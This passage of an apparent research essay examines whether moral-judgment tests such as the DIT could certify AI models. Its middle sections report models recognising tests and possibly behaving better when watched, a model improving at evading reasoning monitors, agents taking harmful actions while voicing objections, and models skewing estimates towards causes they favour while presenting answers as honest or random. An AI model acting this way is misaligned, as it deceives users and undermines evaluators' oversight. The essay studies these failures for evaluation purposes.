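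Researchers have also asked models to adopt a moral outlook, much as Emler's group asked conservatives to answer as radicals. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) prompted a model to express the values of particular political groups or to emphasise a single value. The prompts also affected behaviour in a donation task, where models told to prioritise preventing harm donated 39% less than those told to prioritise loyalty. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), instructions to follow different moral theories changed how models answered trolley problems.

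Lee and colleagues selected their dilemmas by having a language model answer 657 pairs as five kinds of philosopher, including a utilitarian and a follower of Immanuel Kant, who based ethics on duty. In a third of the pairs, at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

Models play some roles better than others. In a companion test to *MoReBench*, they satisfied about 65% of the criteria when told to reason as utilitarians or Kantians, but only 57% when told to follow the philosopher David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept. *MoReBench* suggests that this may be because the better-known theories appear more often in academic writing. Familiarity may also have helped human role-players.

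None of these experiments repeated McGeorge's instructions to fake good or bad on the DIT. The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest, because its prompts elicited particular stages. Rest thought people failed to fake good because they did not understand the higher stages. A model that can produce a chosen stage on request does not have that limitation.

An evaluator could give a model the DIT under the ordinary instructions, then ask it to score as high as possible, then as low as possible, and finally show it the scoring key. If the score hardly rises even with the key, the model was already answering almost as the key requires, perhaps because it endorses postconventional reasoning or perhaps because it knew which answers score well. A very low score on request would show that the model can identify the postconventional items well enough to avoid them. Neither result would show why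 it chose those items under the ordinary instructions.

### Consistent test-wiseness

A high flip rate is a good reason not to certify a model. If the model's judgment depends on the order of the options, its score partly measures the order the evaluator happened to choose. Some variation is acceptable in close cases, where a thoughtful person might also hesitate, but a valid score cannot depend on details that have no moral importance.

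A low flip rate is much weaker evidence in the model's favour. Suppose a model has learned one rule from reading about the DIT: rank highest any meaningful item that appeals to rights or principles everyone could accept. It will choose the same kind of item whatever the order, label or story, and it will pass all of the DIT's checks. A model that weighs the considerations in each dilemma and prefers principled ones could give the same answers.

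To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs dilemmas in which the rule gives a bad answer. One item might appeal to the right to life in a story where nobody's life is in danger, while a plainer one points out that the main character misread a contract. The model that follows the rule will rank the right to life highest, and the other should rank the contract item highest. But a model that passes may have just learned a better rule, so the evaluator has to keep looking for cases where that rule would fail too.

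## Studies of models that recognise tests

An evaluator can keep writing new dilemmas to expose a learned rule, but each one is still a test, and the model may be able to tell. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness; a plainer name is test recognition. It would do no harm if models answered the same way whether or not they recognised the test. Researchers therefore need to find out whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, whether it says so, and whether it answers differently as a result.

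### Telling a test from ordinary use

The simplest method is to show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks.

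AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test-like" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model gives three test transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

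Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families the newest model did best, so later models may well do better.

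The figures depend on details of the method. Questions that worked well with one model could fail almost completely with another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model. They also found that every model tended to classify transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as ordinary use. The writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on ordinary transcripts, so part of what looks like test recognition may be recognition of writing style.

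Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test also suggests that it might. If this raises every transcript's score equally, the AUROC stays the same, but nobody knows whether the increase is equal. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests without being asked, on the untested assumption that the models answer honestly.

None of this work used the DIT, but a model might recognise it because few users ask a chatbot to rate twelve considerations about a famine and rank the top four. The closest evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which models were shown a few items from a 100-item questionnaire. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more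 than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

### Reading recognition from internal activity

A second method uses the model's internal computations rather than its answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that separates one kind of text from another.

In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair indicated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences to get a direction, v. The score of a new prompt x is then

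score(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

where a(x) is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, the unit of text that a model processes. A higher score means the prompt looks more like ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues tried the probes on 100 prompts from real conversations and 100 from a benchmark of honesty, and repeated this with ten different samples. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models.

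That figure is modest, and choosing the best layer inflates it, since the probes did worse than chance at some other layers. But random directions, used as a control, did not separate the prompts in the same way. In the two models whose training stages were public, the distinction was already present before any chatbot training and became clearer after developers trained the models on example answers. Predicting text may therefore be enough to teach a model roughly what a benchmark question looks like.

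Prompt length or odd punctuation could also reveal that a prompt is a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, checked this with Llama 3.3 70B. Their main probe had an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception, which ought to look realistic if they are to work. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the four sets as test-like.

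A probe can show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

### Whether models say so

Evaluators search models' written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test," and most studies find few. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 outputs from each of six models and had GPT-5.4 grade them for signs that the model recognised the test. For every model, at least 93.9% of outputs showed none. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found rates near zero in most of the open models it tested.

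A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it can't recognise a test. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the grade for the output stayed below .19 at every layer, and for most models a random direction did as well. The UK AI Security Institute found a sharper contrast when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the results in February 2026 in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.

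| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from two conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as an evaluation, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that recognition of tests had fallen by about four-fifths, even though the newest model was the best at recognising them. The model was not necessarily hiding anything. People sit exams without remarking on it, and Rest's group argued that people report their own mental operations badly.

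Developers now routinely report on whether their models recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should take the findings on recognition into account. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the absence of remarks about grading or reward is even less reassuring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports improvements on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers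 intend, but also mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

### Desirable answers on questionnaires

Salecha and colleagues tested whether models answer differently once they can infer what the questions are for. They gave models personality questions one at a time, each in a new conversation, or in batches of up to 20. With 20 questions at once, GPT-4's scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. These shifts averaged 1.2 standard deviations of human scores and were always in the direction people find more attractive. With batches of ten, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

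When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, its answers shifted about as much when it saw one item as when it saw five. The shift therefore doesn't seem to come from keeping answers to different items consistent. Rewording the items made little difference, so memorised answers are an unlikely cause. Reversing all the items, so that agreement indicated less of a trait, cut GPT-4's shift from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. A habit of agreeing doesn't explain the remaining shift, because it would have pushed scores on the reversed items the other way.

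Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, are more sceptical of such questionnaires. They separate a respondent's trait from a general pull towards one end of the scale:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

pull = (F + R) / 2 − m

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, F is the average answer to items that indicate the trait, and R is the average answer to items that indicate its opposite. Suppose a model averages 4 out of 5 both on items like "I worry about things" and on items like "I keep my cool". Its trait estimate is 3, the midpoint, and its pull is 1. The model has no particular level of neuroticism and just gives high numbers.

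Across 56 models, this pull towards high numbers accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. It was weaker, but still present, in the commercial models. A questionnaire can therefore look reliable because a model keeps choosing the same end of the scale, so the Cronbach's alpha values above 0.8 that Salecha and colleagues reported are weaker evidence of reliability. Their main result is more secure because it concerns changes within one model, and a general pull towards high numbers does not readily explain why four traits rose and the fifth fell.

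The scoring of moral-judgment tests gives some protection here, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the P score, the N2 score and the C-score unchanged. None of the three scores protects against a preference for whatever sounds admirable.

Newer models can still produce such answers on request. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented people with known personalities. The models answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression, much like McGeorge's participants. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' answers shifted significantly towards the desirable end of all five traits, by amounts comparable to human faking experiments.

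Okada and colleagues then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs of almost equally desirable statements. The model had to choose which statement in each pair described the person better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, though the scores matched the assigned personalities somewhat less well. This remedy would be hard to apply to the DIT, because pairing items of equal desirability would remove much of the contrast between schemas that the test measures.

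Another remedy from survey research is to disguise the question. People reveal more prejudice when judging a described person, such as a job applicant whose details vary at random, than when asked directly about a group. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to people and 11 models. The disguise did not work on the chatbots. Some models rated people from Syria as more socially acceptable than people from Poland, the opposite of how humans rated them, but stereotypes persisted in less explicit tasks. DIT dilemmas also ask about moral views through stories, so the story format alone may not draw out a model's ordinary judgments.

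Weeber and colleagues suggest that an explicit mention of a disadvantaged group triggers behaviour the models learned in chatbot training, and they do not think the models had to recognise a survey. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) likewise found that three models gave more socially desirable answers than people did to questions from an American election survey. If a model gives such answers everywhere, its test score still describes how it ordinarily talks, but the score is misleading if the model's answers are better in tests than elsewhere.

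### Changing recognition and watching the behaviour

Test prompts differ from ordinary prompts in subject and style, so comparing a model's answers to them cannot alone show that recognising the test made the difference. Some researchers therefore keep the prompt the same and alter the recognition. In these activation experiments, they find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

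*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that changing open reasoning models' awareness of being tested significantly affected their safety-related behaviour, and that the effect differed between models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that the affected behaviour in these experiments included compliance with harmful requests. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with similar tools and concluded that recognising tests may modestly reduce the model's bad behaviour in them. The company expected a version that recognised tests much less to behave only slightly worse.

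These experiments need careful controls. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 to do badly on questions about hazardous subjects, then tried to restore its performance by altering its activations. Their probe's direction detected tests well but recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The most effective of the other features recovered 25%, and an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. A change in behaviour after such an intervention is therefore weak evidence about test recognition unless unrelated interventions have clearly smaller effects.

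Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed statements that the model was being tested, which had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The same paper cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, though this is only a correlation.

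The finding by Knecht and colleagues is good evidence against treating every remark about a test as a sign that the answer is false, but much weaker evidence that recognition itself has no effect. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves the cues that revealed the test in the prompt, and the probe results suggest that a model can detect those cues without mentioning them. The two editing experiments also measured different things, and covert action in a long task leaves more room for change than a single answer does. Together, the studies suggest that recognition can change behaviour in some models and tasks, but they do not support a single estimate of the effect's size.

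In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained two small models on harmful advice and measured how far their answers to safety questions shifted. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted at least as much as answers to the others. But one of the models gave nearly normal answers when it reasoned first and worse ones when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. This is another reason for caution about large claims, because a model can do better in a test than in use merely because the settings differ, without recognising the test.

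When recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, even imperfect recognition can distort the result. For example, a model might give harmful advice in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of ordinary conversations for tests, the evaluator will measure a harmful advice rate of 0.2 × 10% = 2%, while users will experience a rate of 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

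### An evaluator that gave no verdict

In one case, a model's recognition that it was being tested led an outside evaluator to withhold judgment. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for risks such as deception, two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. According to the same summary, Apollo's tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

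Apollo said that it could not tell, at least in the time available, whether the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. How often the model said it recognised a test also depended heavily on the test. The UK AI Security Institute recorded such remarks in only 2.3% of its own interactions with an early version of the same model.

METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was that the model might recognise tests. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

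An evaluator of ethical reasoning can decline to interpret a result, as Apollo did. Researchers who use the DIT also discard some results, but mostly because the respondents seem not to have engaged with the questions. Apollo declined because the model seemed to understand its situation too well.

### Respondents who always knew

Everyone who has taken the DIT, including the people whose answers set its norms, knew they were answering a researcher's questionnaire. People may answer differently for different audiences, as Kunka's conservative students did, but Rest's group never had to ask whether a respondent had noticed the test. The group also had no unaware respondents to compare with the aware ones.

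The DIT's checks can detect problems only within a completed test. A respondent that reasons carefully whenever it recognises a test, and carelessly at other times, will pass them. New dilemmas do not help if they still look like test dilemmas.

People can also reason better on a questionnaire than they do at work. Rest's group addressed this by correlating scores with behaviour elsewhere rather than adding another check to the questionnaire. For models, Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a test is alongside its results. With the DIT, that figure would probably be close to 100%, and evaluators could learn little from it about whether recognising the test had changed the answers. They would learn more by giving the model the same moral problem twice, once as a DIT dilemma and once within an ordinary request for help, and checking whether it gives weight to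 the same considerations.

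## Evidence on conduct and what a certificate could claim

People who rely on a certificate need to know what a system will do, as well as how it reasons. Psychologists have found that people who reason at higher stages behave better on average, but only slightly.

### Moral reasoning and conduct in people

Rest and colleagues cite a review in which DIT scores had a statistically significant link with 32 of 47 measures of prosocial behaviour and professional decision-making. If there were no link, chance would produce only two or three significant results. But a count of significant results does not show how strong the link is, since a large study can detect a tiny effect.

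In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), Augusto Blasi reviewed research on delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He concluded that the studies broadly supported Kohlberg's approach, with qualifications in each area. According to *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action*, the correlations between moral judgment and action were consistently small, and Blasi called the distance between what people can judge and what they do the judgment-action gap.

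*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes an experiment by McNamee in which participants encountered a person in distress and had to disrupt the experiment to help. Afterwards, 72% said that helping was right, but only 43% had helped. At least 29% of all participants, or two in five of those who endorsed helping, therefore failed to do what they said was right. People at higher stages helped more often.

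*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* offers another reading, in which the people who did not help had judged, at that moment, that they should not. Their later answers would then reflect a different judgment, made in calmer conditions. This reading removes the inconsistency, but the DIT would still be poor evidence of how people judge in the moment, because they answer it in calm conditions too.

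*Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Wu and Liu, 2014) gives the best estimate of the average link between moral reasoning and behaviour, combining 83 results from 50 studies with 16,738 participants. Moral reasoning correlated .238 with ethical behaviour and −.188 with immoral behaviour, which corresponds to about 6% and 4% of the variation. Standardised tests had a stronger link with ethical behaviour than other measures did, but a weaker one with immoral behaviour. This is a problem for certification, which is mostly about what a system will not do. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) found a link of similar size (.20) between more mature moral thinking and less reoffending in 19 studies of 15,992 offenders.

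Blasi thought that moral identity, the degree to which being moral is part of a person's self-image, might explain why some people act on their judgments. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, found that people with a stronger moral identity behave somewhat better, but that moral identity predicts action no better than other psychological constructs do. Interviews with unusually ethical people suggest that explicit reasoning plays a limited part in how they act. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* reports that none of the 24 such computer scientists and engineers Huff and Barnard interviewed mentioned using a professional code of ethics, although some had written one. The interviewees used reasoning mainly to pursue and defend goals they already had.

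### From an average to one respondent

A correlation of .238 can help a researcher who compares large groups, but it is a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose that scores and conduct jointly follow a normal distribution. If a researcher picks two people at random, the probability that the higher scorer also behaves better is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

For r = .238 this is about 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A person who scores two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people, would be expected to behave only 0.48 standard deviations better than average. Individuals vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.97, so about 31% of people with this score would behave worse than average.

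The true link may be stronger, because a single act observed in a study is a noisy sample of how someone usually behaves. But even a correlation of .50 would raise the first probability to only 67%. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, expect any practical measure of general morality to have at best a small to medium correlation with a person's actual general morality. They advise researchers not to draw conclusions about individuals from such measures, especially where the stakes are high.

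A certificate for a model is a conclusion about an individual. The human correlations describe differences between people, so they don't apply to it. A mistake also has larger consequences than misjudging one job applicant, because an evaluator who misjudges a model may approve the same flaw in every copy.

### Models as observers and as agents

McNamee could not test the same person as both bystander and judge in the same emergency, but researchers can do this with models. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model, as an outside observer, what is right in a scenario. It then puts the model in a matching scenario as the agent and records what it does. The scenario determines in advance which option is the violation.

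Suppose a model condemns the violation in 95 of 100 scenarios as an observer but commits it in 20 as the agent. At least 15 of those 20 violations go against the model's own judgment, and an evaluator who used only the observer's version would miss all of them. *Principled Under Pressure* concludes that post-training, the training phase after a model has learned from text, determines whether a model acts on its moral judgment. It also cites reports by Lynch and colleagues (2025) of leading models that acknowledged an ethical violation in their reasoning and went ahead with it.

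A model with a small gap between its judgments and its conduct can still behave badly, because the comparison uses the model's own judgments as the standard. For example, a model that rates deceiving customers as acceptable, and deceives them, has no gap.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that models and people endorsed on a 40-item questionnaire with the values behind their choices in written scenarios. The average correlation was .32 for models and .41 for people, so both showed a gap. The comparison covers only ten values, which makes the correlation for any one model imprecise, and the scenarios did not test actual conduct. The close similarity between models matters more for certification. Correlations between models were .85 to 1 on the questionnaire and close to 1 in the scenarios. If nearly every model professes the same values, an evaluator cannot use those values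 to tell which model will behave better.

In *HarvestBench* (2026), nine models made 7,201 decisions in a simulated harvest, where they could run over animals or steal from a neighbour's field. When the instructions left out a reminder that moral behaviour was expected, the models almost always ran over the animals. Switching off their reasoning also made them run over animals much more often, but had a smaller effect than removing the reminder. The DIT resembles the version with the reminder because each question directs attention to a moral problem. Most jobs include no such reminder, so a model may not behave at work as its DIT answers suggest.

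Models can also object to an act while carrying it out. *Lumen-bench* (2026) recorded both what models wrote and how they used software tools. Models made a substantive tool call in 16,822 cases, and in 8.57% of these they took a harmful action while refusing or raising an ethical objection in their text. For Llama 4 Scout, the share was about half (137 of 272). Someone who read only the text would have counted these cases as safe refusals.

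Ministral 8B's share was only 0.8%, but it made 880 substantive calls. A low share can mean that a model does harmful things without objecting. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so the study could not calculate a share for them. The study also warns that its percentages depend on a judge's labels, which humans have not checked equally well in every language.

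The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they work as autonomous agents. Models that scored well on tests of moral judgment have acted destructively in fictional companies when they faced conflicting goals or social pressure. Researchers design these stress tests to provoke failures, so the results show that a high-scoring model can act this way but don't measure how often it will.

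Some evidence suggests that moral knowledge can improve conduct when developers connect the two. MINT Lab describes a 2021 experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues in which steering agents' choices with commonsense morality reduced their immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at their tasks. The improvement came from an added mechanism, so the experiment does not show that a model with good moral judgment will use that judgment unprompted.

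### When a model's values shape its other answers

The experiments discussed so far concern models that fail to act on the values they express. Models can also act on their values when they should not. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The user still wanted the most accurate number.

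Most models shifted their estimates in the good cause's favour. In one run, a bet would give the money to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until the estimate fell to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way, the summary of its reasoning included a statement that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest answer. In a similar run, a Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for the good cause.

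A moral-judgment test would probably not detect this failing, which was to mislead someone who asked for an accurate estimate. It might even reward the admirable wish for money to go to a good cause. Other biases were less admirable. Claude models gave a lower probability that an "AI bubble" would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. When users asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities, several models tended to pick the one they preferred and usually presented the choice as random.

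In one experiment, Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade text answers that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher grades to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex. Studies that use a model to judge moral reasoning should therefore hide from it which model wrote each answer.

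Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases were small, that some of the tasks were artificial, and that they did not test high-stakes work. They developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of models. A model that shows no bias may simply have no preference between the outcomes. Even so, the experiments show that an evaluator cannot detect the bias from a single estimate. An evaluator can detect it only by changing the irrelevant detail, such as which side of the threshold helps the good cause, and comparing many answers.

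### Validating a test for a use

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a guide issued by three American professional bodies, ties validity to how people will interpret and use a score. Sun and Schwitzgebel likewise ask whether a measure is valid enough for its purpose. A P score could be good enough for comparing two ethics courses but no help in deciding whether to let a model handle complaints.

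To validate a test for a particular use, an evaluator needs a stated claim, a defined set of situations it covers, and evidence that links scores to conduct in those situations. Suppose an insurance company wants a certificate for a model that answers policyholders' questions. The certificate could claim that the model does not mislead policyholders about what their policies cover, even when the truth will cost the company money. That is better than claiming that the model "reasons well about ethics", which is too vague to check.

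The evaluator then has to describe the situations, including the languages policyholders use, the length of the conversations, the company's instructions to the model and the tools the model can use. The description should also cover how often policyholders are confused, angry or dishonest, and how often a manager's instruction conflicts with policyholders' interests. Records of real conversations are a better source for this than an evaluator's imagination.

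To support the claim with a moral-judgment test, the evaluator would give the test to many models, run each through a sample of these conversations, and count how often it misleads a policyholder. Models with higher scores should mislead less often, even among models of equal general ability. Otherwise the scores may only reflect general ability, as critics of the DIT suspected its scores reflected verbal skill.

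Once evaluators have counted a model's misleading answers directly, they don't need a P score from a moral-judgment test to predict them. The score is useful only if it improves predictions about situations that the trials left out. A test that did this would be valuable because nobody can sample every situation in advance, but showing that it works requires more evidence about conduct.

### What 300 clean trials show

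Suppose that the evaluator runs 300 independent trials and the model never misleads anyone. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut for finding this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials. One failure would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

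A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because it allows for up to 10,000 misleading answers in a million conversations. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten situations and reworded each one 30 times, the model might behave the same way in all 30 versions. In the extreme case there are really only ten trials, and the limit is 26%. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

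n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number of versions of each situation, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for versions of the same situation. With n = 300, m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of trials is about 77 and the limit is close to 4%. Evaluators can quickly run thousands of rewordings on a model, so they can easily overestimate how much evidence they have.

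The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose that in 5% of real conversations a manager's instructions pressure the model to mislead, and that the model gives in in 40% of those conversations. Policyholders would then receive misleading answers in 2% of all conversations, even if the model never failed otherwise. Trials without such instructions would produce no failures, however many the evaluator ran.

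Finally, the model must behave the same way in the trials and in real conversations. If it fails four times as often in real use, as the model that recognised most tests did in the earlier example, a limit of 1% for the trials means a limit of 4% for the policyholders. Undetected failures also raise the limit. If the evaluator's checks catch only half of the misleading answers, 300 trials with no detected failures support a limit of about 2%.

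### Whether anyone can certify morality

Sun and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone could build an accurate "moralometer" for people. It would have to correctly identify which traits and acts are good, weigh them against one another, and apply in the same way across cultures and situations. People who agree that honesty and compassion are virtues may still disagree about whether a blunt, honest person is better than a kind one who tells white lies. Sun and Schwitzgebel list the DIT among measures of moral psychology that do not necessarily reflect how moral someone is.

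Some of their practical objections are weaker for models. Recording people's conduct on a large scale is expensive and invades their privacy, but an evaluator can log everything a model does in a trial. They also want measures to be easy to interpret, and accept that publishing the answer key could help people fake good results. They would limit the damage by not judging individuals, but certifiers can't do the same because a certificate is a judgment of an individual model.

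May and researchers from Google DeepMind are more hopeful in their 2026 *Nature* paper, a roadmap for testing moral competence. UAB Reporter quotes their claim that proof of such competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". If they are right, a reasoning test would add to trials of conduct, because a model that responds to the right considerations should also cope with situations nobody tested.

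*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the three obstacles that the roadmap identifies. One is the facsimile problem. Another is that moral questions involve many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant. The third is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. To rule out memorised answers, the roadmap recommends strange new questions, including one in which a man fathers his own half-brother through artificial insemination. To check that a model responds only to relevant considerations, it proposes changing one detail at a time. A model's judgment of a lie should change if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Differences between cultures may require a global effort to develop separate tests. May does not think that current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones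 might be.

These would be better tests than a familiar dilemma with a published scoring key, but the roadmap's central claim still needs evidence from conduct. The experiments on agents suggest that a model can identify the right considerations when it observes a situation, yet disregard them when it has to act. Tests of competence should therefore require the model to act, and evaluators should check whether high scores predict good conduct in new situations.

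Others propose testing narrower abilities. Kilov, Hendy and their colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, although they assess it through written answers. One of the five skills they examine is recognising when there is too little information to decide. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests only whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a situation. Its method generates stories across different moral concerns and social settings, then checks whether the model picks out the same features after changes that should not matter.

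This method does not rely on a judge model whose own moral sensitivity nobody has established. However, a model that overlooks the same person's interests in every version would also be stable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* likewise proposes testing models for structural conditions, instead of comparing them with people, before anyone decides which values the models should have.

Narrower tests have the strongest case for use in certification. Sun and Schwitzgebel think many of their own objections are weaker when a measure concerns a specific behaviour in a specific setting. An evaluator can check whether a model misleads policyholders without deciding how much honesty matters compared with compassion. However, the result provides little evidence about the model's conduct elsewhere.

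Three well-known rules and schemes for AI address ethically important matters, but none sets a passing standard for how a model reasons about moral dilemmas. An organisation can obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, for how it manages its AI systems. The CertifAIEd programme of the engineering association IEEE assesses systems for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. A company can therefore meet all three without showing that its model reasons well about ethics.

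The evidence an evaluator needs to certify ethical reasoning therefore depends heavily on how they word the claim.

| What the certificate claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model obtained a stated score on a named test | The model version, date, instructions, number of runs and all results, including refusals |
| The model can recognise principled considerations in unfamiliar dilemmas | Private new dilemmas, including some in which the principled-sounding item is irrelevant |
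| The model rarely misleads policyholders in this service | Independent trials that resemble the service, reliable detection of failures, and evidence that the model behaves the same way in real use |
| The model reasons well enough about ethics for any use | Evidence linking its scores to good conduct across very different situations, which no study discussed here provides |
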